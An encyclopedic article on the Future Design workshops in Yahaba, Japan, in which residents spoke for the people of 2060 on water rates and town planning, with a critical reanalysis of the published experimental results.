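# The Future Design experiments in Yahaba, Japan: residents speaking for the people of 2060

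## Yahaba, its water supply and the idea of speaking for future residents

The Future Design experiments in Yahaba are workshops in which residents have planned the town's future as if they were already living around 2060. Yahaba lies in Iwate Prefecture, in north-eastern Japan, and has about 27,000 inhabitants. Researchers including Keishiro Hara and Tatsuyoshi Saijo began the exercises in 2015 with Ritsuji Yoshioka, a town official, when Japan's Cabinet Office wanted every municipality to draw up a plan reaching to 2060. Researchers had tested the method on students playing for small sums of money, and Yahaba drew attention because it applied the method to a real plan. Saijo, writing for the Royal Society of Arts in London, reports that Yahaba was the first municipality to finish its plan, and that residents later agreed to higher water rates to leave a clean supply for their successors.

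### A service that nobody noticed

The town's interest in its future residents grew out of its waterworks, which opened in 1966. *水道事業の現状から見る住民理解と合意形成* (久井 2015), a student thesis on public consent to water charges, reports that the mains served 25,445 of the town's 27,102 inhabitants and gives the service life of a Japanese water pipe as 40 years. Any pipe left from the opening years had therefore reached the end of its service life before the experiments began.

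Nearly all of a waterworks' costs are fixed. A chart in Yoshioka (2013), *「新水道ビジョン」で何故連携が必要なのか！*, a set of slides for a regional meeting on water policy, puts fixed costs at 94.7% of the total and costs that vary with the volume of water at 5.3%. Yoshioka adapted the chart from one by a former health ministry official and did not present it as Yahaba's own accounts, so the figure is best read as typical of waterworks in general. In *矢巾町における住民参加型水道事業ビジョン策定とフューチャー・デザイン*, Yoshioka (2015) showed an audience at Hitotsubashi University what this means for a shrinking population. If 1,000 households now cover the costs and the total stays the same, 800 households must each pay 125% of the old rate, 666 must pay 150%, and 500 must pay double, with no extra money to replace pipes faster.

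Residents saw little of this. Yoshioka described the town's response to a national committee, as recorded in the minutes published by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *第３回 新水道ビジョン策定検討会 議事録（案）* (2012). Officials first planned to send out a questionnaire but could not agree on what to ask. Instead, they approached 1,000 people at a shopping centre and a railway station, and 954 answered. People usually wanted cheaper water that was also safe and tasted good. They had opinions about their tap water but hardly any about the wells, pumps and pipes that supplied it.

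Yoshioka recognised this as a social dilemma, in which each person gains in the short run from a choice that harms everyone in the long run. If all residents press for lower rates, the town cannot afford to renew its pipes, the supply becomes less safe and the eventual rebuilding costs more.

### The water supporters

The town responded by recruiting "water supporters", residents who answered an open call to study the supply with officials and advise on it. They started in fiscal 2008 (the Japanese budget year runs from April to March). Yoshioka told the committee that the first session took place in January 2008, but his later timeline, *将来世代と共創する矢巾町の未来戦略*, gives January 2009. The later date fits better with his count of 27 sessions by March 2012, since the town's water division reports about eight sessions a year, though Yoshioka describes monthly meetings. Eight residents came at first,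 and the group had 21 members by March 2012 and 52 by fiscal 2015.

In the first session, the group talked freely without any briefing and expressed the same wishes as people in the street interviews. Officials then took the group to see the wells and the treatment plant. Earlier tours had stressed the water's safety, but this one stressed that waterworks wear out just as household appliances do. At a tasting afterwards, at least one supporter who had refused to drink tap water picked it as the best.

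Policy discussions began only after that. Because many supporters felt they knew too little to speak, they first wrote down their ideas alone, then discussed them while someone drew the discussion for everyone to see. Officials took part as equals. They first presented a worst case, in which the town protected its finances by replacing nothing, and showed how much of the water supply the ageing parts put at risk. The supporters asked for other scenarios and compared them.

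In March 2012, at the end of fiscal 2011, the supporters themselves proposed to pay more. They wanted to keep the existing tariff and add 200 yen as a reserve for renewal. A sample bill in Yoshioka (2019), *矢巾町におけるフューチャーデザインの実践*, shows that the 200 yen would have been added to each bill, raising a 2,500 yen water charge by 8% to 2,700 yen. Yoshioka does not say how many months a bill covers. The officials were surprised and delighted, but when they looked into the idea, they found that they apparently could not levy the money in that way.

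Yoshioka's 2013 slides compare the supporters with other residents. Of 500 residents, 91.6% thought it necessary to protect the waterworks against earthquakes, yet 88.8% opposed a rate rise to pay for it or leaned against one. Of 20 supporters, 19 favoured the rise or leaned towards it. The supporters had volunteered, so some of this gap may have existed from the start. But at their first session they had asked for lower rates, which points to a real change in their views.

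The water division tried the approach on people who had not come forward by themselves. According to its *住民参加型水道事業ビジョン策定* (2016), it wrote to 500 residents drawn at random from the town register and paid the first 50 who accepted to deliberate. The division reports that many of them changed their views and some called for higher rates, but it gives no counts. These 50 were still a selected group, because they chose to take part and were the quickest to accept. Recruitment clearly mattered elsewhere. In Kochi city, each school district had to supply one "water monitor", and 久井 found that many monitors took part reluctantly and lost interest when their term ended, while some of Yahaba's supporters went on studying the subject.

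### What the supporters left out

In fiscal 2014 the supporters' workshops backed a plan to raise rates and replace pipes every 80 years. That is twice the standard service life, but an official from Yokohama had told the same national committee that his city expected its best-protected iron pipe to last about 80 years.

The officials were nevertheless dissatisfied. The water division concluded that residents found it hard to think about water over the long term, and that discussions that considered future generations were close to impossible under the existing format. In a 2019 article for the Japan Economic Foundation, Yoshioka gave the example of the 200-yen reserve, which would have replaced only a few hundred metres of pipe, too little even for the problems of the day. He thought the reserve's supporters had enough information to judge the matter, but they argued within present circumstances,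 and the result did not necessarily take the safety of later users into account. They had asked what today's customers could reasonably add to their bills, rather than starting from what a household would need in 2050 or 2060 and working back to the rate.

### Saijo's argument

Saijo, an economist at Kochi University of Technology, had identified a similar gap through theory. In *Future Design*, Saijo (2018) argues that markets and elections, the two institutions on which modern societies rely, both serve the living. Markets are very good at meeting the short-term wishes of people with money, and the unborn have none. Elections reward candidates who promise something to voters, so a candidate who offered to enrich people a hundred years from now would lose. Both institutions neglect future people even when they work as intended. More information does not solve this, because the people with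 the most at stake are still absent from the bargaining. Yahaba's officials had seen a similar problem.

People may care about future generations even when nobody is assigned to speak for them. Saijo reports an experiment by Toshiaki Hiromitsu in which members of the public, in groups of three, chose between postponing a public burden for 30 years or more and sharing it across generations. Of the 83 groups in which everyone spoke for the present, 60 (72%) chose to share it. The proportion rose to 57 of 65 (88%) when one member spoke for the future.

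Future Design is a research programme that Saijo and colleagues began in Japan in 2012 to study institutions that lead people to weigh the interests of future generations. In its best-known method, the imaginary future generation, organisers ask living people to speak for the residents of a set future year, as if they had travelled there at their present age. Saijo traces the idea to a dinner after a seminar, where a guest told him that the Iroquois of North America used to make important decisions as if they were living seven generations ahead.

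The programme aims to awaken what Saijo calls futurability. A person shows it when they are happier for giving up a present benefit so that future generations are better off. His model is a parent who eats less when food is short so that the children have more, and he asks whether people can feel the same way about strangers not yet born. By this definition, a resident who votes for higher water rates out of duty, or because the rest of the table has agreed, makes the sacrifice without showing futurability.

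### The laboratory game

Kamijo, Komiya, Saijo and a fourth colleague first tested the device in February and June 2014, and reported the results in *Negotiating with the future* (2016). They recruited 210 students at Kochi University of Technology and analysed the choices of 180, who were split into 12 chains. Each chain had five "generations" of three students, who played one after another.

Each generation had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums and divide the money among its members. The first generation could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Each choice of A lowered both sums by 900 yen for all later generations, while B left them unchanged. Option A always gave the generation choosing it 900 yen more than B, or 300 yen per member. But if all five generations chose A, they received 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, a total of 9,000, compared with 13,500 if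 they all chose B. Later generations could not reward or punish earlier ones.

In seven of the chains, one student in each group drew a card with an instruction to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This student's pay still depended on the group's choice and on how the three split the money, so the student had no added financial reason to favour B. The other five chains had no such member. The instructions used the neutral terms "groups" and "subgroups" and did not mention generations.

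Of the 35 groups that included a representative of the future, 21 (60%) chose the sustainable option B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28%) without one. Among the representatives' fellow group members, 54% ended up in favour of B, compared with 28% of students in the ordinary groups, so the representatives had not simply outvoted the others. The effect was greatest in groups with at least one member whom a separate questionnaire did not class as "prosocial". Ordinary groups of this kind never chose B in nine attempts, while comparable groups with a representative chose it 13 times out of 21. Where all three members were prosocial, the representative made no significant difference.

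The evidence is weaker than 60 group decisions suggest. Each group could read its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, so decisions within a chain were not independent, and there were only 12 chains. Among the first groups in each chain, which had no predecessors to copy, five of seven with a representative chose B, compared with one of five without. This points the same way, but the groups are far too few to settle the matter. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students watched by their professors may have felt obliged to play the part well, and that the players could see their successors in the waiting room. A repeat of the experiment in Bangladesh, with 252 members of the public in each of two places, had mixed results. According to Saijo, the representative raised the share choosing B from 74% to 86% in the rural area of Bogra, but in Dhaka, the capital, the share was 29%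 with a representative and 31% without.

A game of this kind can isolate the effect of the role, because everything else about the choice is fixed and everyone knows which option favours the future. Residents of a town must first work out what people in 2060 will need, with nobody from 2060 to correct them, and then devise the policies as well as choose among them. Saijo likewise distinguishes laboratory experiments, where researchers write the scenarios, from practice, where citizens write them. The students also gave up about 300 yen each, once, whereas residents pay for a rate rise with every bill. The game's results were therefore a reason for Yahaba to try the method, but not an estimate of how well it would work there.

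### A telephone call from Osaka

In October 2014, NHK's current-affairs programme *Close-up Gendai* featured Yahaba's waterworks. Hara, of Osaka University, telephoned Yoshioka, who learned of Future Design through that call, according to Yoshioka's own timeline. The two sides began joint research before signing a formal agreement. In March 2015 they held a trial workshop in which some water supporters spoke for future residents and others for current ones. The water division noted that those speaking for future residents argued far more flexibly. In July 2015 the town signed a joint research agreement with Osaka University's centre for environmental innovation design.

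## The 2015–16 workshops: residents of 2060 negotiate with residents of today

Yahaba held the full exercise between 27 August 2015 and 2 February 2016. About 20 residents met five times, for two and a half hours each, to describe the town they wanted in 2060 and choose what it should do in the next five years to get there. Some spoke as residents of 2060 and others as residents of today, and at the end the two sides had to agree on a list of measures. The main account is *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017), a working paper later revised and published in *Sustainability Science* in 2019.

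Later claims for the method rely heavily on this exercise. The University of Osaka's *Future Design Practices*, a web page listing such projects, describes it as the first to demonstrate that an imaginary future generation affects how people make decisions and reach agreement. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Hara cites the 2019 paper as part of the evidence that the method curbs short-sightedness.

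### How the sessions worked

Ordinary residents' meetings had not helped the town much with long-term questions. They mostly produced complaints and requests about the present, with few constructive ideas, according to Ichioka's *「将来世代に配慮したまちづくり」を行うためのフューチャー・デザインの活用*, a case study written with the town's help.

Most participants in the new workshops came from the water workshops. Saijo (2017) reports in the Japanese article *フューチャー・デザイン* that residents in the water workshops had already helped plan the replacement of the town's pipes up to 2030, with pipes serving hospitals and evacuation centres moved earlier in the schedule. Many participants were therefore used to planning further ahead than most people.

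In the first session, participants looked back at how Yahaba had changed between 1970 and 2015, 45 years that matched the span from 2015 to 2060. In the second and third sessions, they worked out their visions of 2060 in two future groups, A and B, and two present groups, C and D. Saijo reports that six men and 14 women attended the third session, on 19 November. Each group had five members, whose average age was 52 in A, 51 in B and 55 in both C and D. Five town employees and three academics facilitated.

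The organisers told the future groups to become people of 2060, at their present age, and speak for that generation's interests. They were to think about society as a whole rather than themselves or their families. According to the final report to the project's funder, *仮想将来世代との共創によるビジョン設計・合意形成手法の検討* (Hara, 2016), the groups then talked through an example, such as global warming, to get used to the role. They also put on happi, the short coats that people in Yahaba wear at festivals. Interviewers later asked some of them what playing the part had been like.

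Each group met in its own room and did not know what the organisers had told the others, which kept the groups from copying one another. The future groups had to imagine themselves in 2060 and also put society ahead of themselves. The present groups received neither instruction, so either one could explain a difference between the present and future groups. A present group told to set its own interests aside would have helped to separate the two effects, but the design did not include one.

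The organisers gave participants very little information. They told them that the town had 27,675 inhabitants, that its population was not yet falling, and that 71% of its workers were in services, 18% in industry and 11% in farming and other primary production. They said almost nothing about the future. In March 2016, the same research project held a workshop in Suita, a city near Osaka, where participants first agreed on the likely conditions and constraints of 2060. In Yahaba each group largely imagined its own 2060, so the groups may have disagreed partly because they had different futures in mind.

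### Two ways of imagining the town

According to Saijo's account of the November session, two of the groups differed widely. Group A, speaking for 2060, pictured a society full of robots and information technology, with new means of transport. It then asked what was distinctive about Yahaba, and described a pleasant country town beside a city, with no speciality product. It concluded that the town did not need to urbanise, should avoid public buildings that might fall out of use, and should protect its farming landscape.

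Group C, speaking for today's residents, started from current trends. It expected a smaller population, with fewer children, more old people and more people who never marry. It also expected the area around the medical university to grow while other districts declined. Some members said they could not imagine anything so far off. The group proposed attracting information technology firms and elderly care services to create jobs, and supporting marriage, childbirth and child-rearing.

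The researchers called the present groups' approach "problem-solving" and the future groups' approach "strength-extending". The present groups took problems such as a shortage of nursery places and carried them forward to 2060. One of their leading proposals was free medical care for children. The future groups looked for existing strengths the town could build on. They proposed a Galactic Railroad transport line, named after the railway in Kenji Miyazawa's story *Night on the Galactic Railroad*. Local tradition places the railway's starting point on Mount Nansho, the town's symbol, and KUAS's *Future Design Research Center (FDRC)* records a related proposal to turn the mountain into a nature park named after Miyazawa. The future groups also wanted farmers to process and sell their own produce.

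These ideas are certainly different, but that doesn't mean they will benefit people in 2060. Accounts also differ on how realistic the future groups were. Saijo credits them with considering various constraints when they ranked their measures, and with setting deadlines. Yoshioka wrote in 2019 slides that nobody in their discussions questioned whether an idea was feasible. Both may be right about different stages, since ranking measures forces a group to make choices that it can avoid while imagining a future.

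A nationwide online survey described in Hara's report gives some support for the contrast. Some people answered for themselves and others on behalf of future generations. Those answering for themselves gave more priority to economic growth, inequality and pensions, while the others gave more to the ageing population and the global environment. No facilitator or talkative participant could have steered these answers. But respondents chose from a list of issues, so the survey cannot show whether speaking for future generations helps people think of new policies.

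### From 24 measures to two agreed lists

Before the fourth session, on 12 January 2016, the researchers drew up a list of 24 measures from the earlier discussions. Twelve had come up only in the present groups and twelve only in the future groups, but the researchers did not say which were which. Each group chose the ten measures it thought the town should carry out within five years and divided 100 points among them to show their relative importance.

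The negotiations took place on 2 February. Group A met D, and B met C, so each pair had one future group and one present group. The groups first explained their choices to each other. They then went back to their own rooms to reconsider, but Saijo reports that they hardly changed their rankings in response. When the pairs met again, their interests clashed at first, but they reached agreement by dropping some measures and merging others. Hara reports that this was not easy and that both sides used tactics such as trying to win the other over.

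Seven of the ten measures on A and D's final list came from the future groups, as did six of the ten on B and C's. Hara and colleagues concluded that preferences in decision-making had shifted towards future generations. The town added the agreed proposals to its regional revitalisation plan.

### Checking the headline result

The arithmetic below, which is not part of the paper, uses the published tables to test this conclusion. "Future measures" are the twelve measures that came from the future groups.

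Half of the 24 measures were future measures, so ten measures picked at random would include five of them on average. A random list would include at least six about 34% of the time, and at least seven about 11% of the time. Two independent random lists would together include 13 or more future measures about 7% of the time. The result therefore leans towards the future groups, but chance could fairly easily produce a lean this large.

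The groups' own choices before they negotiated are more revealing.

| Pair | Future group's first list | Present group's first list | Agreed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 9 future measures (A) | 5 future measures (D) | 7 future measures |
| B and C | 5 future measures (B) | 7 future measures (C) | 6 future measures |

Each pair finished exactly halfway between its two starting positions, so the negotiations left the overall share of future measures unchanged at 65%. The four groups had chosen 26 future measures in 40 picks, and the two agreed lists contained 13 in 20.

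The future groups did not always favour future measures more than the present groups did. Working alone, C, a present group, chose seven, two more than B, a future group. After negotiating with B, C accepted a list with six. Only group A clearly favoured the future groups' ideas. A random list would contain nine or more future measures only about once in 700 attempts, so A's choice is hard to attribute to chance. But B, which was also told to speak for 2060, split its choices evenly.

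Hara and colleagues write that both present groups chose more than half of their measures from the future groups' ideas. Their table shows this for group C, but group D chose exactly half. Saijo's earlier article gives the two groups' combined total as 11 of 20, which he calls about half, whereas the later table gives 12. This difference of one measure matters because the result rests on a margin of one or two measures per list.

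Free medical care for children is even harder to reconcile with the claim that preferences had shifted. The present groups wanted it, and Saijo reports that the future groups strongly opposed it because it would leave a financial burden to later residents. Hara (2020), in the slides *フューチャー・デザインの政策応用の可能性と効果*, still uses it as the example of how the two sides' values differed. Yet it ranked third on both final lists, so the future groups gave way on the measure that had divided the two sides most openly.

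The example also shows the limits of counting measures by which group thought of them. A five-year-old who received free care in 2015 would be 50 in 2060, so some of the benefit could reach the people the future groups were speaking for. Unlike in the laboratory game, nobody had established which choices would leave later people better off. Choosing a measure also cost participants none of their own money, so the result provides little evidence about futurability.

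### Ideas that the present groups had not had

Hara and colleagues can best reply that the present groups adopted ideas they had never produced themselves. The researchers' unlabelled list included only measures that one side alone had raised, so neither present group, C or D, had come up with any of the twelve future measures. Of the present groups' 20 picks, 12 were future measures, including a plan for farmers to process and sell their produce and a proposal that made use of Mount Nansho. Only six of the future groups' 20 picks came from the present side.

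On this reading, the exercise had its effect before anyone negotiated. The future groups added options, and residents speaking for today recognised the good ones. This would have addressed the officials' complaint about the water supporters' discussions. It is also a more modest claim than reconciling generations, because a town could get the same benefit by asking some residents to write proposals from the standpoint of 2060 and letting everyone else choose among them.

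The evidence for this claim is better, but still incomplete. The researchers compiled the list knowing which side had raised each measure. If they unintentionally picked the future groups' more attractive proposals, or worded them more attractively, all four groups might have preferred them for that reason. They also left out anything both sides had suggested, which sharpened the contrast between the two halves of the list. Groups may also like another group's ideas because they are new. To test this, the organisers would have needed to have two present groups exchange proposals and compare how many each adopted from the other.

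Merging proposals in the final session added further uncertainty. When a pair combined a present measure with a future one, somebody had to decide which side to credit. The margins are so narrow that crediting one or two items differently could change the main result.

### Four groups and the people who ran them

The 20 or so participants provide far less evidence than 20 separate people would, because members of a group influenced one another. The comparison is effectively between two future groups and two present ones. Hara and colleagues do not report assigning residents to the groups at random. The groups were similar in age and sex, but the researchers could not rule out that one of them happened to contain more imaginative people, or more parents of young children. Hara's report also says that 20 to 25 people attended each session and that a few members changed each time, although each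 future group kept a stable core.

Small differences in procedure can also affect discussions of this kind. Hara's report acknowledges that a group's decisions may have depended on how the facilitator ran the session, or on what the first speaker said and how. In a student trial on Japan's electricity supply, the project's researchers found that changing the order of the topics changed the proposals. With only two groups on each side, such effects may not cancel out. Groups A and B had identical instructions but differed by four measures, while the averages for the future and present groups differed by one.

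Another difficulty, according to the report, is that it was unclear which point in time each group had in mind while negotiating. Everyone was choosing measures for the next five years, but the future groups were supposed to judge them from 2060. If some of their members slipped back into thinking as residents of 2016, the final lists came partly from people of today negotiating with one another.

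The facilitators and the people who analysed the discussions knew which role each group was playing. A facilitator who expects a future group to be inventive may encourage its bolder suggestions but not similar ones from other groups, and an analyst may notice inventiveness more readily where theory predicts it. This possible bias matters most for the contrast between "problem-solving" and "strength-extending" groups, which depends on how the researchers interpreted the conversations. The counts of measures leave less room for interpretation, though they depend on the researchers' list.

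The authors had also designed or run the exercise they were evaluating. According to the project's staff list, Hara directed the project, Saijo designed and carried out the deliberation experiments, Yoshioka ran the sessions in Yahaba, and Masashi Kuroda helped to run and facilitate them. The fifth author, Shuji Kurimoto, led the project's work on putting the method into practice. They had a stake in the method's success, as did the people who wrote most later evaluations in Yahaba. But people close to an exercise often understand it best, and this team published the tables that let readers question its conclusion.

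The participants' background could have made the role's effect look smaller or larger. Former water supporters in the present groups may already have cared about the long term, which would have made the two sides more alike and hidden some of the effect. People with years of practice in town workshops may also take to the role more easily than their neighbours would. According to Hara's report, a further session with residents drawn at random from the town register was planned for 20 March 2016, but the 24 measures and the negotiations came from the earlier participants.

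A Finnish experiment gives some idea of how much the imaginary journey adds to ordinary discussion. *For the Sake of the Future* describes a citizens' assembly that contributed to long-term planning in the Satakunta region. Some participants imagined themselves in the future without having aged, much as Yahaba's future groups did. Deliberation itself made people more willing to consider future generations' perspectives, while the imaginary journey had only a modest effect on whether they took those perspectives.

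## What playing the role did to participants: interviews and the 2017 workshops

The lists of measures produced in the 2015–16 negotiations are little evidence of whether speaking for 2060 changed the people who did it. Researchers looked for this change by interviewing former participants at length. In early 2017 they also ran new workshops, in which every resident spoke for both the present and the future and filled in a questionnaire after each session.

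### Two selves in one person

In *Becoming Sympathetic to the Needs of Future Generations*, Nakagawa, Hara and Saijo (2017) interviewed two Yahaba residents who had actively spoken up as people of 2060, and asked them what playing the role had been like. The study was phenomenological, meaning that the researchers used the residents' own descriptions to find out what the experience consisted of.

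The researchers concluded that playing the role leads people to recognise that a present identity and a future identity already coexist in them. Participants found this intellectually satisfying rather than uncomfortable, because they could look back at their present selves with a sense of superiority, though letting go of the present took mental effort. The researchers thought that these good feelings gave people a motive to support sustainable policies.

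Hara's slides from January 2019 summarize the interviews in a drawing of a present self and a future self having "a big quarrel" while a third, thinking self considers them both. Hara wrote "futurability?" beside the drawing. The question mark is warranted because futurability involves a sacrifice, whereas the interviewees enjoyed looking further ahead than they used to and gave up no money or services to do so.

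### How Miki got to 2060

Nakagawa and Saijo (2020), in *Future Design as a Metacognitive Intervention for Presentism*, profile two women from Yahaba's future groups, whom they call Miki and Mikiko. Both were in their 40s and gave interviews six months after the workshops ended. They may well be the same two people as in the 2017 study, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

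Miki, a mother of two, already belonged to a residents' panel on the town's waterworks. The organisers told her to imagine travelling to the future at her present age, but she could not picture herself there. She tried imagining herself as a woman of 80 instead and was reluctant to speak. Her group began to discuss free medical care and daycare, which mattered a great deal to her. Then Mr Omura, aged 70, said that they were living in the future, so they could assume that someone had solved such problems long ago.

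The remark surprised Miki. She realised that her worries about childcare had kept her thinking about the present, and she put them aside. She began to think about what sort of town would be interesting to live in, and was soon leading the discussion that produced the Galactic Railroad transport line. She thought it a pity that such a town would exist only when she was old, and gradually began to imagine living there at her present age. When her group later met residents speaking for today, she was amused that they were still talking about childcare. She did not look down on them, because she thought she would have argued the same way in their place.

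Mr Omura's remark helped Miki because it let her assume that the childcare problem would be solved. She was confident that Japan would not leave it unsolved for 40 years. But a future group that made the same assumption about water pipes would overlook the problem that had led Yahaba's officials to Future Design.

Mikiko also began by imagining herself at 80, and thought an unchanged Yahaba would suit her well enough. She changed her mind when a student of about 20 said she hoped the town would be easier to live in by then. Both women needed a remark from another member, as well as the organisers' instruction, to take on the role, so whether people manage it may depend on who happens to be in their group.

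### Four interviews and a theory

Nakagawa and Saijo wanted to explain how one person can hold two conflicting outlooks. They drew on metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. Besides Miki and Mikiko, they interviewed two residents of Uji, a city in Kyoto Prefecture that had held similar workshops. Each interview lasted one to two hours, and the researchers searched the 129 pages of transcripts for signs of metacognition.

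The interviews showed that participants checked whether they were really thinking as future people. Yumi, from Uji, kept asking herself whether she was passing off her own selfish ideas as those of a later generation. Participants also found ways to reconcile their present and future outlooks. Months after the workshops, Mikiko still sometimes told herself that the town had to act now or it would be too late. Satoshi, also from Uji, helped found a network of nearly 20 former participants because he feared losing the future perspective.

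The researchers had expected to find people monitoring their own thinking, and their questions made that result hard to avoid. They asked participants how they had managed to adopt the future perspective, which anyone would answer by describing their efforts to adopt it. The study included nobody who had spoken only for the present. Nakagawa and Saijo call for larger samples or a questionnaire to check whether the findings apply more widely.

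Yoshioka arranged the researchers' interviews in Yahaba. In *Standing in the Shoes of Future Generations*, an article on Sophia University's website, a researcher recalls visiting the town to interview a participant who was "adept at" visualising the future. The interviews therefore probably describe the experience of people for whom the role worked. A resident who wore the happi coat for several sessions but kept thinking from the standpoint of 2015 would have described it differently.

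In July 2022, Nakagawa and Saijo deleted a sentence from their paper about recording the voices at the workshops and analysing them afterwards (*Correction*, 2022). They stated that this did not affect their conclusions, which is reasonable because the conclusions came from the interviews. But the deletion leaves Miki's memory, six months later, as the evidence for what Mr Omura said and how it affected her.

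### Everyone takes both roles

Agreement between separate present and future groups takes intensive negotiation and possibly many meetings, so Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues tried having each person take both roles (*Effects of experiencing the role of imaginary future generations in decision-making*, 2021). This also let them follow how each person's thinking changed, which researchers had not examined closely in real town workshops.

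The organisers drew 1,000 names at random from the town register, offered a reward for taking part and accepted the first 26 people who said yes. They ranged in age from their 20s to their 80s, and 18 were women. The organisers divided them into four groups, balanced for age and sex, and kept the membership of each group the same throughout. Groups A and B planned the town's public housing, while C and D planned its other public facilities. Unlike those in 2015–16, the participants received detailed information, including where the facilities were, what they cost to build and run, and how much people used them.

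The groups met in separate rooms for two and a half hours on each of three days:

- On 14 January 2017 they discussed their topic without any special instructions, and so as residents of today.
- On 12 February they put on happi coats and discussed the same topic as residents of the future, at their present ages.
- On 4 March they chose their own standpoint, but had to give reasons for their proposals and advice to the next generation.

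Facilitators made the same remarks at the same points in every group, which reduced one source of bias in the earlier exercise.

The design adapted a field experiment by Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, which used the same kind of game Kamijo and colleagues had tried with students. Players first imagined themselves as the next generation and asked the current one to make a particular choice. They then returned to their own position and chose. Yahaba's residents took the roles in the opposite order, starting with the present.

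The article gives the target year as 2050, but Hara's slides give 2060. The earlier date is more likely, because even the slides quote a questionnaire item about life in Yahaba in 2050.

Taking the future role pushed some groups in different directions. An appendix to the article, *Summary of main points discussed by each group in each session*, lists their proposals. In January group A wanted to rebuild old town housing in order of need. Speaking for the future in February, it proposed to renovate and consolidate the housing, build nothing new and sell the vacant land. Group D wanted to close little-used facilities in January to save money, but in February it imagined a growing population and asked for facilities that stayed open 24 hours a day. Among its advice to later residents was that Yahaba would be a good town anyway and was fine as it was.

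### Small changes in the questionnaires

Participants rated each statement from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (very much agree). Hara and colleagues report four statements on which the average rating differed between sessions.

| Statement | Session 1 (present) | Session 2 (future) | Session 3 (own choice) | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people of today are responsible for the issues being debated | 3.65 | 3.25 | 4.00 | p < 0.05 |
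| I want my children's and grandchildren's generations to continue living in Yahaba | 3.58 | 3.96 | 4.33 | p < 0.05 |
| Yahaba will probably be a comfortable place to live in 2050 | 3.72 | 4.00 | 4.22 | p < 0.10 |
| Yahaba's welfare is a serious problem | 4.62 | 4.39 | 4.56 | p < 0.10 |

Hara and colleagues conclude that the experience clearly changed participants' perceptions. They emphasize the rise in responsibility from 3.25 to 4.00, because people who feel responsible for a problem are more likely to help with it. But the rating had fallen from 3.65 to 3.25 when participants took the future role, so the overall rise was 0.35 points. The wording may have caused some of the dip, because a person speaking as a resident of 2050 could take "the people of today" to mean the people of either 2017 or 2050.

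The four results also come from a set of 33 statements that appeared in the questionnaire after every session. The full questionnaire is in an earlier discussion paper with the same title by Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues (2019). If nothing had changed, about 1.7 of the 33 statements would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance, and about 3.3 the 10% threshold. The researchers found that two passed the 5% threshold and four the 10% threshold. They used Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing three sessions on one statement but not for testing 33 statements.

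The number of respondents fell from 26 to 24 to 20. The published averages appear to cover whoever answered each time, so they could rise because less enthusiastic people stopped coming. For example, if the six people missing from the third session had given responsibility an average of 3.0 in the first, the other 20 would have started at 3.85 rather than 3.65. The researchers matched each person's answers across sessions for their statistical tests, which gives the tests some protection against this problem, but not the averages in the table.

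Everyone took the roles in the same order, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. By March the participants had also spent seven and a half hours discussing their town with neighbours, which could by itself make people fonder of Yahaba and more hopeful about it. Yahaba's water supporters had come to favour higher rates without playing any role. The study had no comparison group that met three times as residents of today, which would have helped to separate the effect of the role from that of discussion.

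### Thinking from both standpoints

After the third session, participants also rated how far they had thought from the standpoint of people living now and how far from that of future generations. The two ratings were positively correlated (0.52), and 14 of the 20 people gave both the same score. Hara and colleagues call this viewpoint-sharing and conclude that the two standpoints can coexist in one person without competing.

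The correlation is fragile. With only 20 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The article prints every combination of scores, so readers can recalculate the result. Without the two people who gave both statements the top score, the correlation drops to about 0.35 and is no longer statistically significant.

A general tendency to agree with statements could also produce it. Someone who ticks "agree" throughout will appear to think from both standpoints, and half of the respondents ticked "agree" for both. The researchers made this problem worse by grouping people by how strongly they agreed. The "low" group was the six people who gave 3 or less to either statement, the "medium" group was the ten who gave 4 to both, and the "high" group was the four who gave at least one 5 and nothing below 4. Two people who gave 3 to both were therefore "low", even though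 they gave the two standpoints equal weight.

The high group felt more strongly than the low group that people today were responsible (4.50 against 3.33) and that they must pass on what they enjoy (4.50 against 3.17). It also thought more highly of the reasons for its own proposals (4.75 against 3.00). The groups differed significantly on nine statements, and on all nine the average rose from low to medium to high. One of the nine was that welfare is a serious problem for Yahaba, although Hara and colleagues had suggested that this concern fades when people take the future standpoint. People who were agreeable, or who had simply enjoyed the workshops, could have answered the same way.

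Some of these averages are based on even fewer people than the groups contained. The high group's 4.67 for the importance of feasible policies cannot be an average of four whole-number scores, so one member must have left the question blank.

No one measured viewpoint-sharing before the participants took the future role, so the high scorers may already have held both standpoints. According to Hara's slides, the first questionnaire measured social value orientation, the weight people give to others' gains compared with their own. These results could have shown whether the high scorers were more prosocial from the start, but the article does not compare them with the viewpoint-sharing scores.

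### What participants wrote down

Participants also listed up to five considerations that had mattered most to them in each session. Software split their answers into words and grouped words that often occurred together, and the researchers treated each group as a topic. They gave more weight to considerations that participants had ranked higher.

Hara and colleagues report that participants' concerns widened from session to session. In the first session people wrote about the buildings, including security and access for disabled users. In the second they wrote more about quality of life, and in the third about the wider community. The researchers see this as a sign of growing empathy with neighbours as well as future generations.

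The detailed scores in the 2019 discussion paper make the trend look less general. Averaged over all four groups, relationships with local residents scored 0.00, 0.05 and 0.15 across the three sessions. Almost all of the final figure came from group A, which scored 0.54, while B and C scored zero and D scored 0.07. Only group B wrote about security and access in the first session. The topic most directly about later generations, whether to preserve things for them, came up only in group C, where its score fell from 0.25 to 0.08 and then to zero.

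### Water officials in Suita

Hara later applied the method to water supply again, the subject Yahaba had started with. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) describes work in Suita, a city of about 370,000 people in Osaka Prefecture. Fifteen employees of the city's waterworks, in their 20s to 40s, met five times in August and September 2022.

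In three groups of five, they first discussed the city's water in 2050 as people of today. They then examined decisions that the waterworks had made about 30 years earlier, such as a plan for a reservoir that the city never built, and advised the officials of that time. This prepared them for the remaining sessions, in which they spoke as residents of 2050 and advised the officials of 2022.

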